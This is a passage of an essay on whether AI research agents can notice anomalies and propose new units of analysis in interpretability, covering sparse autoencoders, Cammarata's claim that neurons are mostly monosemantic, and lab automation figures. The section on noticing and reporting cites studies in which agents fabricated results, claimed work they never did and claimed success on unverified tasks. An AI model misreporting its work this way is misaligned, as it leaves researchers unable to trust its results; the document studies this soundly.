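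Only the response in the last row of the table leads to a new unit, and it isn't always the best one. The toy calculation of absorption supports the reinterpretation, and new labels were the right response to the failed probe on the Othello network. Peripheral changes can also go too far. One of Galileo's opponents admitted seeing mountains on the moon but proposed that a transparent crystal sphere enclosed them, so that the moon was still perfectly round.

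According to Chinn and Brewer, scientists often change theories only after they have seen several anomalies that a rival theory explains better as a group. An agent with no other unit in mind therefore has little reason to give up latents.

### Noticing, testing and reporting

To notice an anomaly, an agent needs some idea of what a normal result looks like. *Agon* (2026) describes an automated research system that trained a robot policy to handle an object. The policy never touched the object in 1,280 attempts, but the system recorded every attempt as normal. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often such errors occur. *When plotting, LLMs see what they expect to see* (Couch and Altman, 2025) describes a similar problem with plots that contradict what a model expects.

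People also miss things, especially when they are looking for something else. Itai Yanai and Martin Lercher gave students data on step counts and body mass index that formed a picture of a gorilla when plotted. According to the blog Infovore, the odds of finding the gorilla were 4.8 times as high for students with no specific hypothesis to test as for those with one, though the study had only 33 students. The 2025 blog post *Your AI can't see gorillas* reports that language models missed the gorilla too. An agent told to label latents is in the same position as the students with a hypothesis.

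The largest study of how agents handle evidence is *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026), in which GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B were run more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight scientific domains. In one task, the agent had to identify the metal ions in a simulated solution by adding reagents, heating it and watching for colour changes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then labelled the steps in a sample of transcripts with categories such as hypothesis, test, evidence and change of belief, and recorded which steps depended on which. On 25 transcripts, its labels agreed with those of human experts 95.7% of the time.

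| What the agent did | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|
| Gathered a result and carried on without using it | 68% |
| Stated a hypothesis without designing a test of it | 53% |
| Never updated a belief | 71% |
| Revised a belief because a result contradicted it | 26% |
| Brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

These rates show that agents rarely revise their beliefs, but they don't show how often agents should have done so, since an agent whose first hypothesis is right has nothing to revise. Agents left results unused most often in tasks with a well-defined procedure (82% of transcripts), where many results may not matter, but the rate was still 60% in tasks that required testing hypotheses. The study has no human comparison, and GPT-4o dates from 2024.

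Other experiments test whether models look for evidence against their own ideas. In Peter Wason's 1960 task, people learn that 2-4-6 fits a hidden rule, then propose other triples and hear whether they fit. Many guess "increasing even numbers" when the rule is any increasing sequence. According to *Failing to Falsify* (2026), 6 of Wason's 29 participants announced the correct rule on their first try, and 21 did eventually. *FALSIFYBENCH* (2026) turns the task into games for language models. Models that mostly proposed examples fitting their current guess were much more likely to fail.

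The same habit would mislead an agent labelling a latent. If the agent thinks the latent represents Arabic script and tests only Arabic passages, it can discover that the latent doesn't fire on "al-", but not that it also fires on something else. The agent needs to test both Arabic and non-Arabic passages, and the explainer built by Marin-Llobet and Ferrando writes both kinds.

Agents also struggle to work out what a hypothesis predicts. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) tested models on problems whose true cause the researchers knew. The models could interpret the decisive evidence and find it in a full experimental record, but they could not derive what measurements their own candidate hypotheses predicted. An agent with this weakness might read the Arabic-script results correctly and still not see that "two separate latents" and "one surface" make different predictions about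 activations that lie between the two.

*Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) reports that three of five agents given an open-ended problem in a physical simulation defended incorrect explanations of their findings. Agents reproduced the correct result when researchers told them which quantity to measure. Five agents are too few to estimate a failure rate, but the difference between working with and without that guidance matters here because choosing a unit of analysis largely means choosing what to measure.

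Instructions can help agents respond to results that do not fit their hypotheses. In *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026), unguided agents often changed several variables at once and read new evidence as support for their first hypothesis, as human learners do. They did better with structured guidance. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (2026) describes a protocol that requires agents to record each hypothesis and attach evidence to it. In a materials problem, one agent entered a hypothesis with a score of 0.58 and lowered it to 0.18 after refuting it. Stronger models kept revising hypotheses until they reached a verdict, whereas GPT-4.1 either left its hypotheses unchanged or revised them once, though each model had only three runs.

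An agent can also notice a bad result and misreport it. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites MLR-Bench, a benchmark whose researchers found fabricated or invalid results in about 80% of the cases they inspected. *Into the Unknown* (2026) asked agents to write follow-ups to 15 papers from US national laboratories and, according to *Beyond fabrication*, counted 114 integrity failures. In most of them, the agent claimed work it had never done or reported numbers that contradicted its own records. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an agent that claimed success on all eight of its tasks when none had passed verification. The gap between claimed and verified successes closed when the software required verification before accepting a claim.

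Some of these errors look more like carelessness than dishonesty. Claude Opus 5 submitted a latent for Portuguese even though its own test showed that the latent responded more strongly to English. Claude Opus 4.6 reported that an SAE idea had failed, although a bug had kept it from running.

### Two unpublished research questions

Few tests give an agent enough time and money to follow up an unexpected result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 for model use, extra money for GPUs and full access to the web. The original researchers then graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would.

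The first question was whether people can measure and control a language model's personality traits through changes to its weights. The second was about prior-fitted networks (PFNs), transformers that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when a PFN becomes less accurate on new data, and it could read the network's activations.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing GPU machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand, 9 had expected an agent to get stuck on errors it could not resolve. The reviewers liked the agents' initial hypotheses, which resembled the reviewers' own early ideas, but they gave the personality paper 2 out of 6 and the PFN paper 1, both clear rejections.

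Kirgis and colleagues identify five reasons for the failure:

- The agents judged poorly what counts as publishable research.
- They responded to criticism without creativity.
- They did not abandon dead ends.
- They managed their time and money badly.
- They drifted away from their instructions.

The agent on the personality question had planned to explore for 42 hours and compare three methods, but it settled on one method after five hours.

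The PFN agent considered six approaches and dropped all of them within 14 hours, with more than 100 hours left. It then wrote a paper arguing that no alarm of the required kind could exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed it, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". He added that, in his experience, the signals the agent had tried don't work, so the measurements were probably right and the inference was wrong. The failure of a few hand-designed statistics could mean that the network's internals contain no useful signal, or that the agent had picked the wrong quantities. A failed hypothesis in interpretability leaves a similar doubt, because the researcher may have divided the network into the wrong units.

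Two incidents come close to being surprises left unexplored, a problem that is not among the five reasons. Earlier researchers had found that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely. The agent working on the personality question found that training on only the style of such answers did not have this effect. David Africa, who reviewed the paper, thought this result significant because it was unexpected. He also suspected that the agent failed to produce misbehaviour largely because its training texts were small and home-made. Repeating the experiment with larger and more varied texts would help to show whether the texts caused the result.

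In the other incident, a replication on a second PFN seemed to reverse the agent's negative finding. The agent checked the statistics and found an error. This was a good response, but the result contradicted the agent's draft, and people tend to check unwelcome results most carefully. One case can't show whether the agent would check a welcome result as carefully.

These agents accepted negative evidence too readily, rejecting ambitious hypotheses after small tests, but then kept their overall approach. Their own review never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. They mostly responded to it by narrowing claims and adding caveats, which are peripheral changes in Chinn and Brewer's terms.

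The study covers only two papers. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and might have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. They repeated the PFN question with GPT-5.6 Sol, which used up its $3,000 in just over two days and showed many of the same failures. It did find a real dataset, whereas the PFN agent had relied almost entirely on synthetic changes.

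### Possible causes

One suggestion is that models learn to treat odd results as obstacles because training rewards them for finishing tasks. The evidence for this is only indirect. Ríos-García and colleagues found that a model's reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation in success, and the software around the model for 1.5%. This suggests that the cause lies in training, but it does not single out any particular reward. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the task itself rewarded finishing, because the agent had to submit a paper and could not report that it had nothing worth publishing.

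A second suggestion is that an agent's context, the text it can read while working, fills up with its own earlier conclusions. Chanin suspected this when Claude kept building on its first improvements to the SAE. Ríos-García and colleagues tested a related idea by starting agents with part of a transcript from an earlier run. In tasks with a well-defined procedure, a failed transcript did little harm. In tasks that required testing hypotheses, agents improved only when they received almost all of a successful transcript. So a bad start is probably not the whole explanation.

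A software bug in the study by Kirgis and colleagues provides a cruder test, because it wiped the agent's context 14 times in the PFN run and five times in the other. The two runs produced about equally poor papers, but after each wipe the agent went back to its project files, which presumably contained its earlier conclusions.

There is more direct evidence that summaries leave out odd results. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes four attempts at autonomous research in which models reported success despite obvious failures. The researchers traced this to the models judging experiments by report files written along the way instead of the raw logs. For example, an agent that reads "label confirmed, 94% accuracy" would not learn that the other 6% were all instances of "al-".

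Agents also usually start each project without memory of the last. This could matter a great deal for inventing new units, because the circles that led to feature manifolds turned up in several separate projects. Nobody seems to have tested whether memory would help an agent connect anomalies across projects. Kirgis and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve over 30 trials of a complex board game, even though they could keep notes.

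### The cost of chasing every anomaly

People often dismiss or ignore results that do not fit, so matching them is not a high standard for agents. Chinn and Brewer describe chemistry undergraduates whose correct measurements contradicted what they believed, and 45% of the students said the measurements were wrong. In another experiment, people who were told that 20% of the data might be in error often assumed that the errors were the results that contradicted their hypothesis. After Luis Alvarez and his colleagues reported iridium evidence for a meteor impact at the end of the Cretaceous, palaeontologists held a conference on mass extinctions at which nobody mentioned iridium.

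Dismissing surprises can also be sensible. The physicist Richard Muller estimated that a scientist who rejects every claim of a great discovery will be right 95% of the time. A person with time to check only a few results has good reason to dismiss surprises, but an agent can check far more. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), scientists working with agents that audited research records found 14 times as many valid errors as scientists who reviewed the records by hand.

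Suppose an agent tests the label of every latent in a dictionary of 4,096. Suppose also that 41 labels (1%) are really wrong in some way, that the test catches a wrong label 80% of the time, and that it flags a correct label by mistake 5% of the time. The first round produces about

$$4{,}055 \times 0.05 \approx 203$$

false leads, along with 33 real ones. The agent can then retest every flagged latent on new passages and keep only those that fail again.

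| Rounds of testing | False leads left | Real mismatches left | Share of leads that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 203 | 33 | 14% |
| 2 | 10 | 26 | 72% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 21 | 98% |

At half a day per lead, a person would need 118 working days to work through the list after one round and 18 days after two. A person who instead sampled 100 latents at random would come across about one of the 41 wrong labels. With a dictionary of 131,072 latents, the first round would produce about 6,500 false leads, and two more rounds would reduce them to about 16.

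The retests remove only errors that vary by chance, so a bug that splits the same words wrongly every time would remain after every round. Most of the 26 real mismatches would also probably have a known explanation, such as absorption. To find any that count against latents as a unit, the agent would have to work out what each explanation predicts. The models in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* could not do this.

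## People propose a unit and agents test it at scale

Even if agents never propose a unit, they could save people a lot of work testing one. A person would choose the unit and decide what counts as success, and agents would apply the unit to every part of a network and report how often it worked. If reading one neuron takes five minutes, one person would need 3,200 eight-hour days, or about 13 working years, to read all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an early language model. A thousand agents working at the same speed would finish in about 26 hours.

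The clearest case so far concerns the oldest unit, the neuron. On 15 October 2026 the interpretability company Goodfire published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay by its researcher Nick Cammarata. He had helped write the 2020 article that used the cat-and-car neuron to argue for superposition, and in 2023 he started a project at OpenAI to label neurons automatically. He now thinks that most neurons have one main meaning, and that researchers can study a network through its own parts without first untangling them. Adopting this view would restore an old unit rather than add a new one, but it would change how anyone who works with SAEs thinks about networks.

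### A V shape

Cammarata went back to the grid of images that excite the cat-and-car neuron, which he had seen hundreds of times. The blogger thezvi, in *I Can See Everything*, quotes his account of spending a few seconds wondering "what one thing this might be". His answer was a V shape. Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* explains that a cat's pointed face has this shape, and so does the front of a car seen at an angle. Pool-table corners and bullet-train noses also excite the neuron, while round shapes inhibit it. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it does not fire for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

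In 2020 the researchers looked for something that cats and cars share and decided there was nothing. The new description, a V shape, accounts for pool tables and trains better than "cats and cars" does, but it accounts less well for the whiskers and furry legs in the images generated to excite the neuron. According to Head Topics, Cammarata revised the essay on 30 October to say that the neuron still detects cats and cars, and that the V shape is what they have in common. This makes the claim more plausible but weaker. If a whiskered face excites the neuron more than a plain V does, "V shape" is only part of the description. Someone could test this with drawings of plain Vs and with cat faces that have rounded outlines.

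Cammarata also reports more than a hundred neurons in InceptionV1 that each detect a pose across cars, dogs and other objects. This could explain why dog neurons carried part of the car signal, an observation that was one of the original reasons for proposing superposition.

Cammarata calls the general pattern recursive generalization. A neuron learns one thing and then learns related things. One neuron in a language model detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In superposition, by contrast, the features that share a neuron are unrelated. If he is right, the items that share a neuron should resemble each other, and the neuron should have learned them one after another. Researchers with copies of a model saved during training could check the order.

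Cammarata lists five reasons why a neuron might look polysemantic: bad tools, bad explanations, bad learning, recursive generalization and superposition. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad* reports some of the details, including network designs that hampered learning in the deeper layers. But none of the five reasons fits very well with a one-neuron example from Bricken and colleagues (2023), in which training gives the neuron two unrelated meanings without superposition. Evidence against superposition is therefore not necessarily evidence for recursive generalization.

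### What the percentages count

| Model and date | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL, 2023 | Neurons that an automatic project could interpret | 1.7% |
| GPT-2 XL, 2026 | Neurons with one main meaning, in a random sample of 500 | About 70% |
| Qwen3-32B, 2026 | Neuron poles with one main job | About 90% |

Cammarata estimates that in Qwen3-32B, a language model from Alibaba, another 7% of poles have two related jobs and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He says he found similar results in much larger models, including Kimi K3.

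A pole is one end of a neuron's range, either its positive activations or its negative ones. Poles matter in Qwen3-32B because its neurons are gated. Each neuron computes two totals from its input. It turns the first into a gate, which is close to zero for most negative totals, and multiplies the gate by the second total to get its activation. With a gate of 2, a second total of 3 gives an activation of 6, and a second total of −3 gives −6. The activation scales a fixed list of output weights, so the neuron's output at −6 is the opposite of its output at 6.

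A neuron might respond to French at one end, or pole, and to legal language at the other. It counts as two parts with one job each if the unit is the pole, but as one part with two jobs if the unit is the neuron. If 90% of poles have one main job, then between 80% and 90% of neurons have one main job at each end, depending on how often the remaining poles belong to the same neuron. The share of neurons with a single meaning overall also depends on how often the two ends do related jobs, which the 90% figure doesn't measure.

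The model and the unit both changed between the 1.7% and 90% figures, so the jump does not measure progress, as thezvi also points out. Comparing the two GPT-2 XL figures keeps the model fixed, but the test still changed. In 2023 GPT-4 wrote a short explanation of each neuron, and the project scored how well the explanation predicted the neuron's activations. A neuron with one meaning that GPT-4 failed to put into words would count as a failure in 2023 and a success in 2026, so both figures could be right about the same neurons.

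Chance in choosing the 500 neurons makes little difference. If the true share is 70%, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{500}} \approx 0.02$$

so about 95% of random samples would give a figure within 4 percentage points of it. Anyone who thinks the real share is 30% must disagree with Cammarata about what counts as one meaning. He treats a neuron with two or three related meanings as "one neuron with a few grouped meanings", and Head Topics notes that the Qwen figures depend on the thresholds chosen.

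### What the AI tools did

The V shape was Cammarata's idea. He told MIT Technology Review that it took him about five seconds, after thousands of hours studying the model. AI's contribution to the audits is much less clear. Hindustan Times says that he reached the 70% figure "working alongside modern AI tools". Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* suggests that frontier agents could do much of this kind of analysis. Neither account specifies whether the tools collected examples, wrote the descriptions or decided how many meanings each neuron had. The answer affects how far to trust the figures, because telling a model to look for one meaning probably makes it more likely to find one.

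The GPT-2 XL audit didn't require agents, since a person could read 500 neurons in about 42 hours at five minutes each, but a complete map of a large model would require them. Goodfire has an interest in this, since *Thinking in Silico*, The Cognitive Revolution's interview with Goodfire's chief technology officer, Dan Balsam, also discusses a machine-learning research agent that costs $1,000 a month. Press coverage of the essay doesn't connect that agent with Cammarata's work.

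This case is good evidence that a person can reinterpret an old unit and then use AI to help check the idea on hundreds of new examples. It is weaker evidence that agents can run such a check unsupervised.

### Objections

Some people at OpenAI were delighted, and an anonymous employee who posts as Roon thought it might be remembered as a major moment in the history of science. Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. Thezvi quotes a post that describes them, including Leo Gao, as finding the essay "fine". IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the dangers of AI, responded with a sceptical parable. Thezvi thinks he became only slightly less pessimistic.

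Nanda thinks the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. Cammarata argues that polysemanticity is often "more a claim about the observer than the neuron", because it means only that nobody has found a good explanation yet. He gives the example of a neuron that fired mostly on "pr", but also on some encoded web addresses and some Bengali text. He decoded the addresses and found "pr" words, and translating the Bengali supported the same pattern. This is a strong example because the odd cases turned out to follow the rule. "Do it yourself" is a weaker example because no rule about letters covers it.

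Nanda also worries about combinations of neurons. His example, in Hindustan Times, is a neuron for pointed objects that forms part of a plan to take over the world when it fires together with one for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion pairs of neurons, so even a large group of agents could not read them all. Cammarata answers that explanations constrain each other, as in a crossword, so understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding just the part one cares about. He has not yet shown this for a whole network. He also suggests that studying a network's own mechanisms might be most of what researchers need, but he labels that idea highly speculative. He calls the essay a working hypothesis, and its technical companion paper had not yet come out when IBTimes UK reported on the essay.

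Even if every neuron had exactly one meaning, there could still be features that no single neuron represents. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) found examples in the same image classifier by training SAEs on its early layers. The SAEs revealed curve detectors that were not apparent in individual neurons and that filled gaps in the known set. They also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with clearer meanings. The cat-and-car neuron is in a later layer, so this result doesn't contradict the V shape, but it is evidence against using neurons alone.

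Transformers raise a similar problem, because only their MLPs have neurons. Balsam expects researchers at Goodfire and elsewhere to need several tools. He suggests a method that finds small multi-dimensional regions for the running list between layers, parameter components for attention, and something simpler for MLPs, which he considers fairly sparse and tractable already. Cammarata's claim fits MLPs well.

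### How easily an observer finds one meaning

Hyperdimensional describes a hypothetical neuron that fires for red sports cars, shotguns, kiwifruit, ceramic tiles, warships and insulin, all of which are produced in Italy. The example shows that inputs that seem unrelated can have a simple explanation. It also shows the risk of accepting a false explanation, because a clever observer can find something in common among almost any six things.

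The danger can be put in numbers. Let $s$ be the share of neurons that really have one meaning, and suppose a judge recognises these 90% of the time. Let $f$ be how often the judge mistakenly finds one meaning in a neuron that has several unrelated ones. The share that the judge reports is then

$$0.9\,s + f\,(1 - s)$$

If the reported share is 70%, the true share depends heavily on $f$:

| How often the judge unites unrelated meanings ($f$) | True share with one meaning ($s$) |
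|---|---|
| 0% | 78% |
| 20% | 71% |
| 40% | 60% |
| 60% | 33% |

Researchers could estimate $f$ by mixing the passages that activate two randomly chosen neurons and asking the judge what the mixture has in common. Agents could do this thousands of times. The control is imperfect because passages that activate the same neuron may look more alike than a random mixture, which would make it easier for the judge to find a false common theme. But an audit without any such control has the weakness Cammarata finds in earlier work, where a plausible explanation could pass evaluation without being correct.

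The number of meanings a neuron seems to have also depends on the observer's vocabulary. The forum post *polysemanticity is a misnomer* gives the example of tarouf, an Iranian concept with no English word. A neuron for tarouf could seem to have one meaning to a Persian speaker but several to an English speaker, who needs several phrases to describe it. A comment on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* extends this to models, which may use concepts that people don't have.

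There is some evidence that models group things in ways people would not. In *Signal in the Noise*, Gong et al. (2026) used counterintuitive patterns of interference shared by two small models to design interventions. These changed the behaviour of larger models, including one with 70 billion parameters, in predictable ways and required no access to the larger models' internals. If the groupings were accidents of training, they should not carry over like this, so the result supports Cammarata's view that they are not arbitrary. It is less encouraging for his view that people can read them, since the shared structure aligned only weakly with human intuition.

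*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the opposite premise, that neurons commonly respond to several distinct concepts, and uses a group of agents to explain them on that basis. A system designed to find several meanings and one designed to find a single meaning could each produce a large, consistent set of labels for the same neurons, so running more agents wouldn't settle which premise is right.

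A better comparison would give both systems the same neurons and the same number of words per neuron, then test how well their descriptions predict activations on new inputs. For the image neuron, "V shapes" would be tested against "cat faces, cat legs and car fronts". The short description should predict activations better on pool tables, though the list might do better on legs. Either result would be more informative than the number of neurons a judge found clean.

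### Credit for other units in 2026

Outsiders can't easily tell whether AI systems suggested any of the other units that people proposed or revived in 2026. Arora and colleagues' paper on neuron circuits lists four authors, all people. Author lists are weak evidence, though, because most journals and conferences don't accept AI systems as authors. An agent could have written much of the code, or even suggested the main idea, without being listed.

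The methods make it slightly clearer that people chose the kind of unit and the computer found the individual units. In natural language autoencoders, a language model writes every description, but people decided that an activation's explanation should be a piece of text and designed the training. The Jacobian lens picks out the representations in the J-space automatically, but people first defined what it should look for.

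Researchers could make the division of work between people and agents much clearer by publishing the conversations or logs in which an idea first came up. A note like "we used AI tools" could mean anything from correcting grammar to proposing the unit. If a paper claims that an agent invented a unit, readers could also check the logs to see whether a person had mentioned it earlier.

### Whether a large test can produce the next anomaly

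Testing units at scale has exposed problems with them. Bricken and colleagues found feature splitting when they trained dictionaries of several sizes. Heap and colleagues ran the same procedure on trained and random networks and found that labelling scores can be misleading. In both cases the researchers changed one condition and compared the results, and labelling more latents from one dictionary would not have revealed either problem.

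The website *Neuron Persona Library* reports a test of all 442,368 MLP neurons in a model. Its makers pushed each neuron up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Another 35,074 replies were off topic. The makers used the same procedure on several models, and readers can compare layers and look up individual neurons.

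We would learn little from one strange reply, but 34,220 of them can be sorted by layer, by pole and by the kind of person the model claimed to be. They are not yet an anomaly for neurons as a unit, because pushing a model hard in a random direction might produce nearly as many. The first control would be to test this. If neurons produced many more strange replies than random directions did, the replies could help test Cammarata's reading.

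Agents could label each pole from the passages that activate it, predict how pushing it should change the model, and compare the prediction with the model's reply. Suppose the passages suggest a pole for cooking terms, but pushing it makes the model claim to be a sailor. One such mismatch could be a labeling error, but thousands would suggest that what activates a neuron is a poor guide to what it does. Cammarata already leans toward this view. Hyperdimensional quotes him comparing neurons to "control flow", the part of a program that decides which instructions run next, and calling monosemanticity (having one meaning) "almost the wrong question". He would rather ask what a neuron lets through and keeps out.

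Agents could also look at the poles that Cammarata couldn't explain, where scale would help. A sample of 500 poles contains only 10 to 20 unexplained ones if the rate is 2% to 4%. At that rate, a model with a million neurons has 40,000 to 80,000 unexplained poles out of two million. If one in a hundred of these shared some cause that nobody has thought of, the sample would probably contain none of them, while the full sweep would contain 400 to 800. Agents would have to save the passages and effects for every unexplained pole, because nobody could group the poles from a total alone.

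## The argument that agents cannot leave their frame, and how to test it

Checking every neuron in a large model could give agents more anomalies than any person has had to work with. A sceptic can accept this and still expect no new unit to come of it, for these reasons:

1. Agents improve only what an evaluator scores.
2. Every evaluator in interpretability presupposes a unit of analysis.
3. On those evaluators, a new unit at first scores no better than the old one.

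On this argument, an agent that tried a new unit would drop it. Several writers have made parts of this case. *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) warns that AI could produce many incremental results while paradigm shifts become rarer, because developers optimise these systems to work within existing frameworks. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) describes AI scientists as excellent at recombining known ideas but limited so far in making deep conceptual leaps. *Quo Vadis?* (2026) finds them most effective inside research programmes that people design and direct.

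These judgements are about the record so far. The three premises, if true, would explain that record and give a reason to expect it to continue.

### Working without a score

An agent doesn't need a score to make a proposal. If asked for ten ways to divide a network, it will write ten. *The Non-Optimality of Scientific Knowledge* (2026) proposes building AI systems specifically to explore paradigms. One would look for structural similarities among the current paradigm's anomalies. Another would develop rival frameworks from different starting axioms and compare how they describe the same phenomena. A third would restate results from one formalism in another to find out which difficulties come from the phenomena and which from the formalism. In interpretability, the third system might restate seven weekday latents as a circle, which could resolve a puzzle about how the latents are related.

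The sceptic can reply that the score still influences agents through training. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Reinforcement learning is harder to use for choosing a new research direction.

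The best evidence for this reply comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) tested public models on abilities relevant to AI research. In one task the models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff judged useful, according to Newsroom America. In another, the models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, who worked on the study that gave agents two unpublished research questions, said he was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks.

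Designing an evaluation is much like designing the score for a new unit, since both require deciding what is worth measuring. But the staff judged whether the designs were useful to METR, and the models they tested were weaker than the ones AI companies use internally. The result suggests that present agents have poor judgement when nobody gives them a score, but it doesn't show that agents need one in principle.

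### Scores that name no unit

Most scores given to agents presuppose a unit of analysis. The F1 score on SynthSAEBench assumes that the unit is a direction, and the silhouette score for grouping heads assumes that it is a head. However, a researcher can score a description of a network by how well it predicts what the network will do after a change.

If the test changes the input text, the score doesn't refer to any internal part of the network. Changes inside the network are harder to choose fairly, because a test that deletes neurons would favour descriptions that use neurons. Random changes to the weights favour no unit, but many would probably do little except add noise. Mixing several kinds of change seems like the best compromise.

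The score also needs a limit on length, because the full network, used as its own description, would predict everything. Minimum description length provides this limit by counting the bits needed to write the description and to correct its errors. For example, in the model that counts characters in a line of text, ten SAE latents trace a curve, usually with two active at a time. Naming the two active latents takes $\log_2 45 \approx 5.5$ bits, and giving the strength of each to a precision of 4 bits takes 8 more, or 13.5 bits per token in all. If there are 128 possible counts, giving the position on the curve takes $\log_2 128 = 7$ bits per token. Over a million tokens the curve saves 6.5 million bits, far more than it takes to write down either the curve or the ten directions once.

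Someone who prefers latents could shorten their code by adding that only neighbouring latents are active together and that one amount largely determines the other, but they would then have described the curve. So this score gives researchers a reason to move towards curves, even though curves are not part of its definition.

The score is not completely neutral, because a description's length depends on the language it is written in. A language with a short command for "sparse sum of directions" favors SAEs, although the advantage shrinks as the data grows. The researcher must also decide how much error to allow, a choice similar to setting λ. The score only compares descriptions, so someone still has to think of the curve.

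### Whether a new unit starts out behind

The history of SAEs contradicts the claim that a new unit scores no better at first. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* used the same kind of score that OpenAI's labelling project had used for neurons, and the latents scored higher than neurons. Bricken and colleagues' blind ratings also favoured latents. An agent that could write any program and was guided only by this score would have had a reason to abandon neurons as its unit.

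It might have done so partly for bad reasons. Heap and colleagues later found that latents from random networks could get similar scores, and Arora and colleagues found that much of the latents' advantage in building circuits came from how earlier researchers had measured neurons.

SAEs started out worse than neurons at reconstruction, since neurons reproduce a layer's activations perfectly. An early attempt on a small language model was also inconclusive, and latents looked sharper only as researchers trained on more data. An agent that gave each idea 20 minutes of training might have abandoned SAEs.

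The sceptical argument is therefore strongest for agents that are scored on one unit and limited to short trials. Most experiments so far impose both conditions, but experimenters could change them. The sceptic's remaining evidence is that agents without a score seem to choose badly.

### The optimistic argument

The case for expecting new units also has three premises:

1. People made their units by recombining existing ideas.
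2. Agents recombine ideas well.
3. Agents' abilities are rising fast.

The ancestry of SAEs supports the first, and even the sceptical *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* grants the second. But an agent also has to choose which ideas to combine. Mechanist's smaller graph contains about 13,000 interpretability studies, or about 84 million pairs. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time in August 2026. That many agents could try every pair in about 39 days if each pair took one 20-minute experiment.

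However, the SAE and the J-space both came from ideas outside interpretability. Mechanist's larger graph has 43 million papers, or more than 900 trillion pairs, and the same agents would need over a million years to try them all. These numbers give only a rough scale, since most pairs don't suggest any experiment. But an agent clearly needs judgement about what to try.

*How are Scientific Concepts Birthed?* (2025) describes Battleday and Gershman's distinction between the "easy" problem of AI for science, solving well-defined problems, and the "hard" problem, generating new ones. The optimistic case depends on progress on the easy problem leading to progress on the hard one. Most of the evidence for fast progress concerns the easy problem. For example, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI systems went from about 20% success on CORE-Bench in 2024 to saturating the benchmark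 fifteen months later. In CORE-Bench, a model has to reproduce a paper's results from its code and data.

### What the laboratories claim

In September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures on how much of their research AI systems now do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announces that the company has an "automated research intern", a system that completes clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

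According to the same post, people still set the research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. Over the previous six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up very little of it. This is weak evidence about what agents can plan, because a plan takes fewer words than the code that carries it out.

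Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three measures for the public to track, including the share of AI research that AI does. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains how the company built its R&D Automation Index. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from internal records in July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then examined how people and AI did the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator rated the degree of automation on a scale developed by Epoch AI.

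| Level | Who does the work | Share of Anthropic's AI research, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AL3 or above | AI does at least large portions of a task, under close human direction at AL3 | Over 90% |
| AL4 ("leads") | AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt, and a person supervises | 26% (under 1% in February) |
| AL5 | AI identifies a problem, decides what to do, and develops, tests and deploys a solution alone | None |

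If a person told an agent to "try splitting the weights instead of the activations" and the agent did everything that followed, the agent could count as leading even though the person had proposed the unit. An agent that proposed a new unit unprompted would be doing part of what AL5 describes. The index could climb to nearly 100% without any agent doing this, because such a proposal might be one task among 15,000. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges two other problems, the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work.

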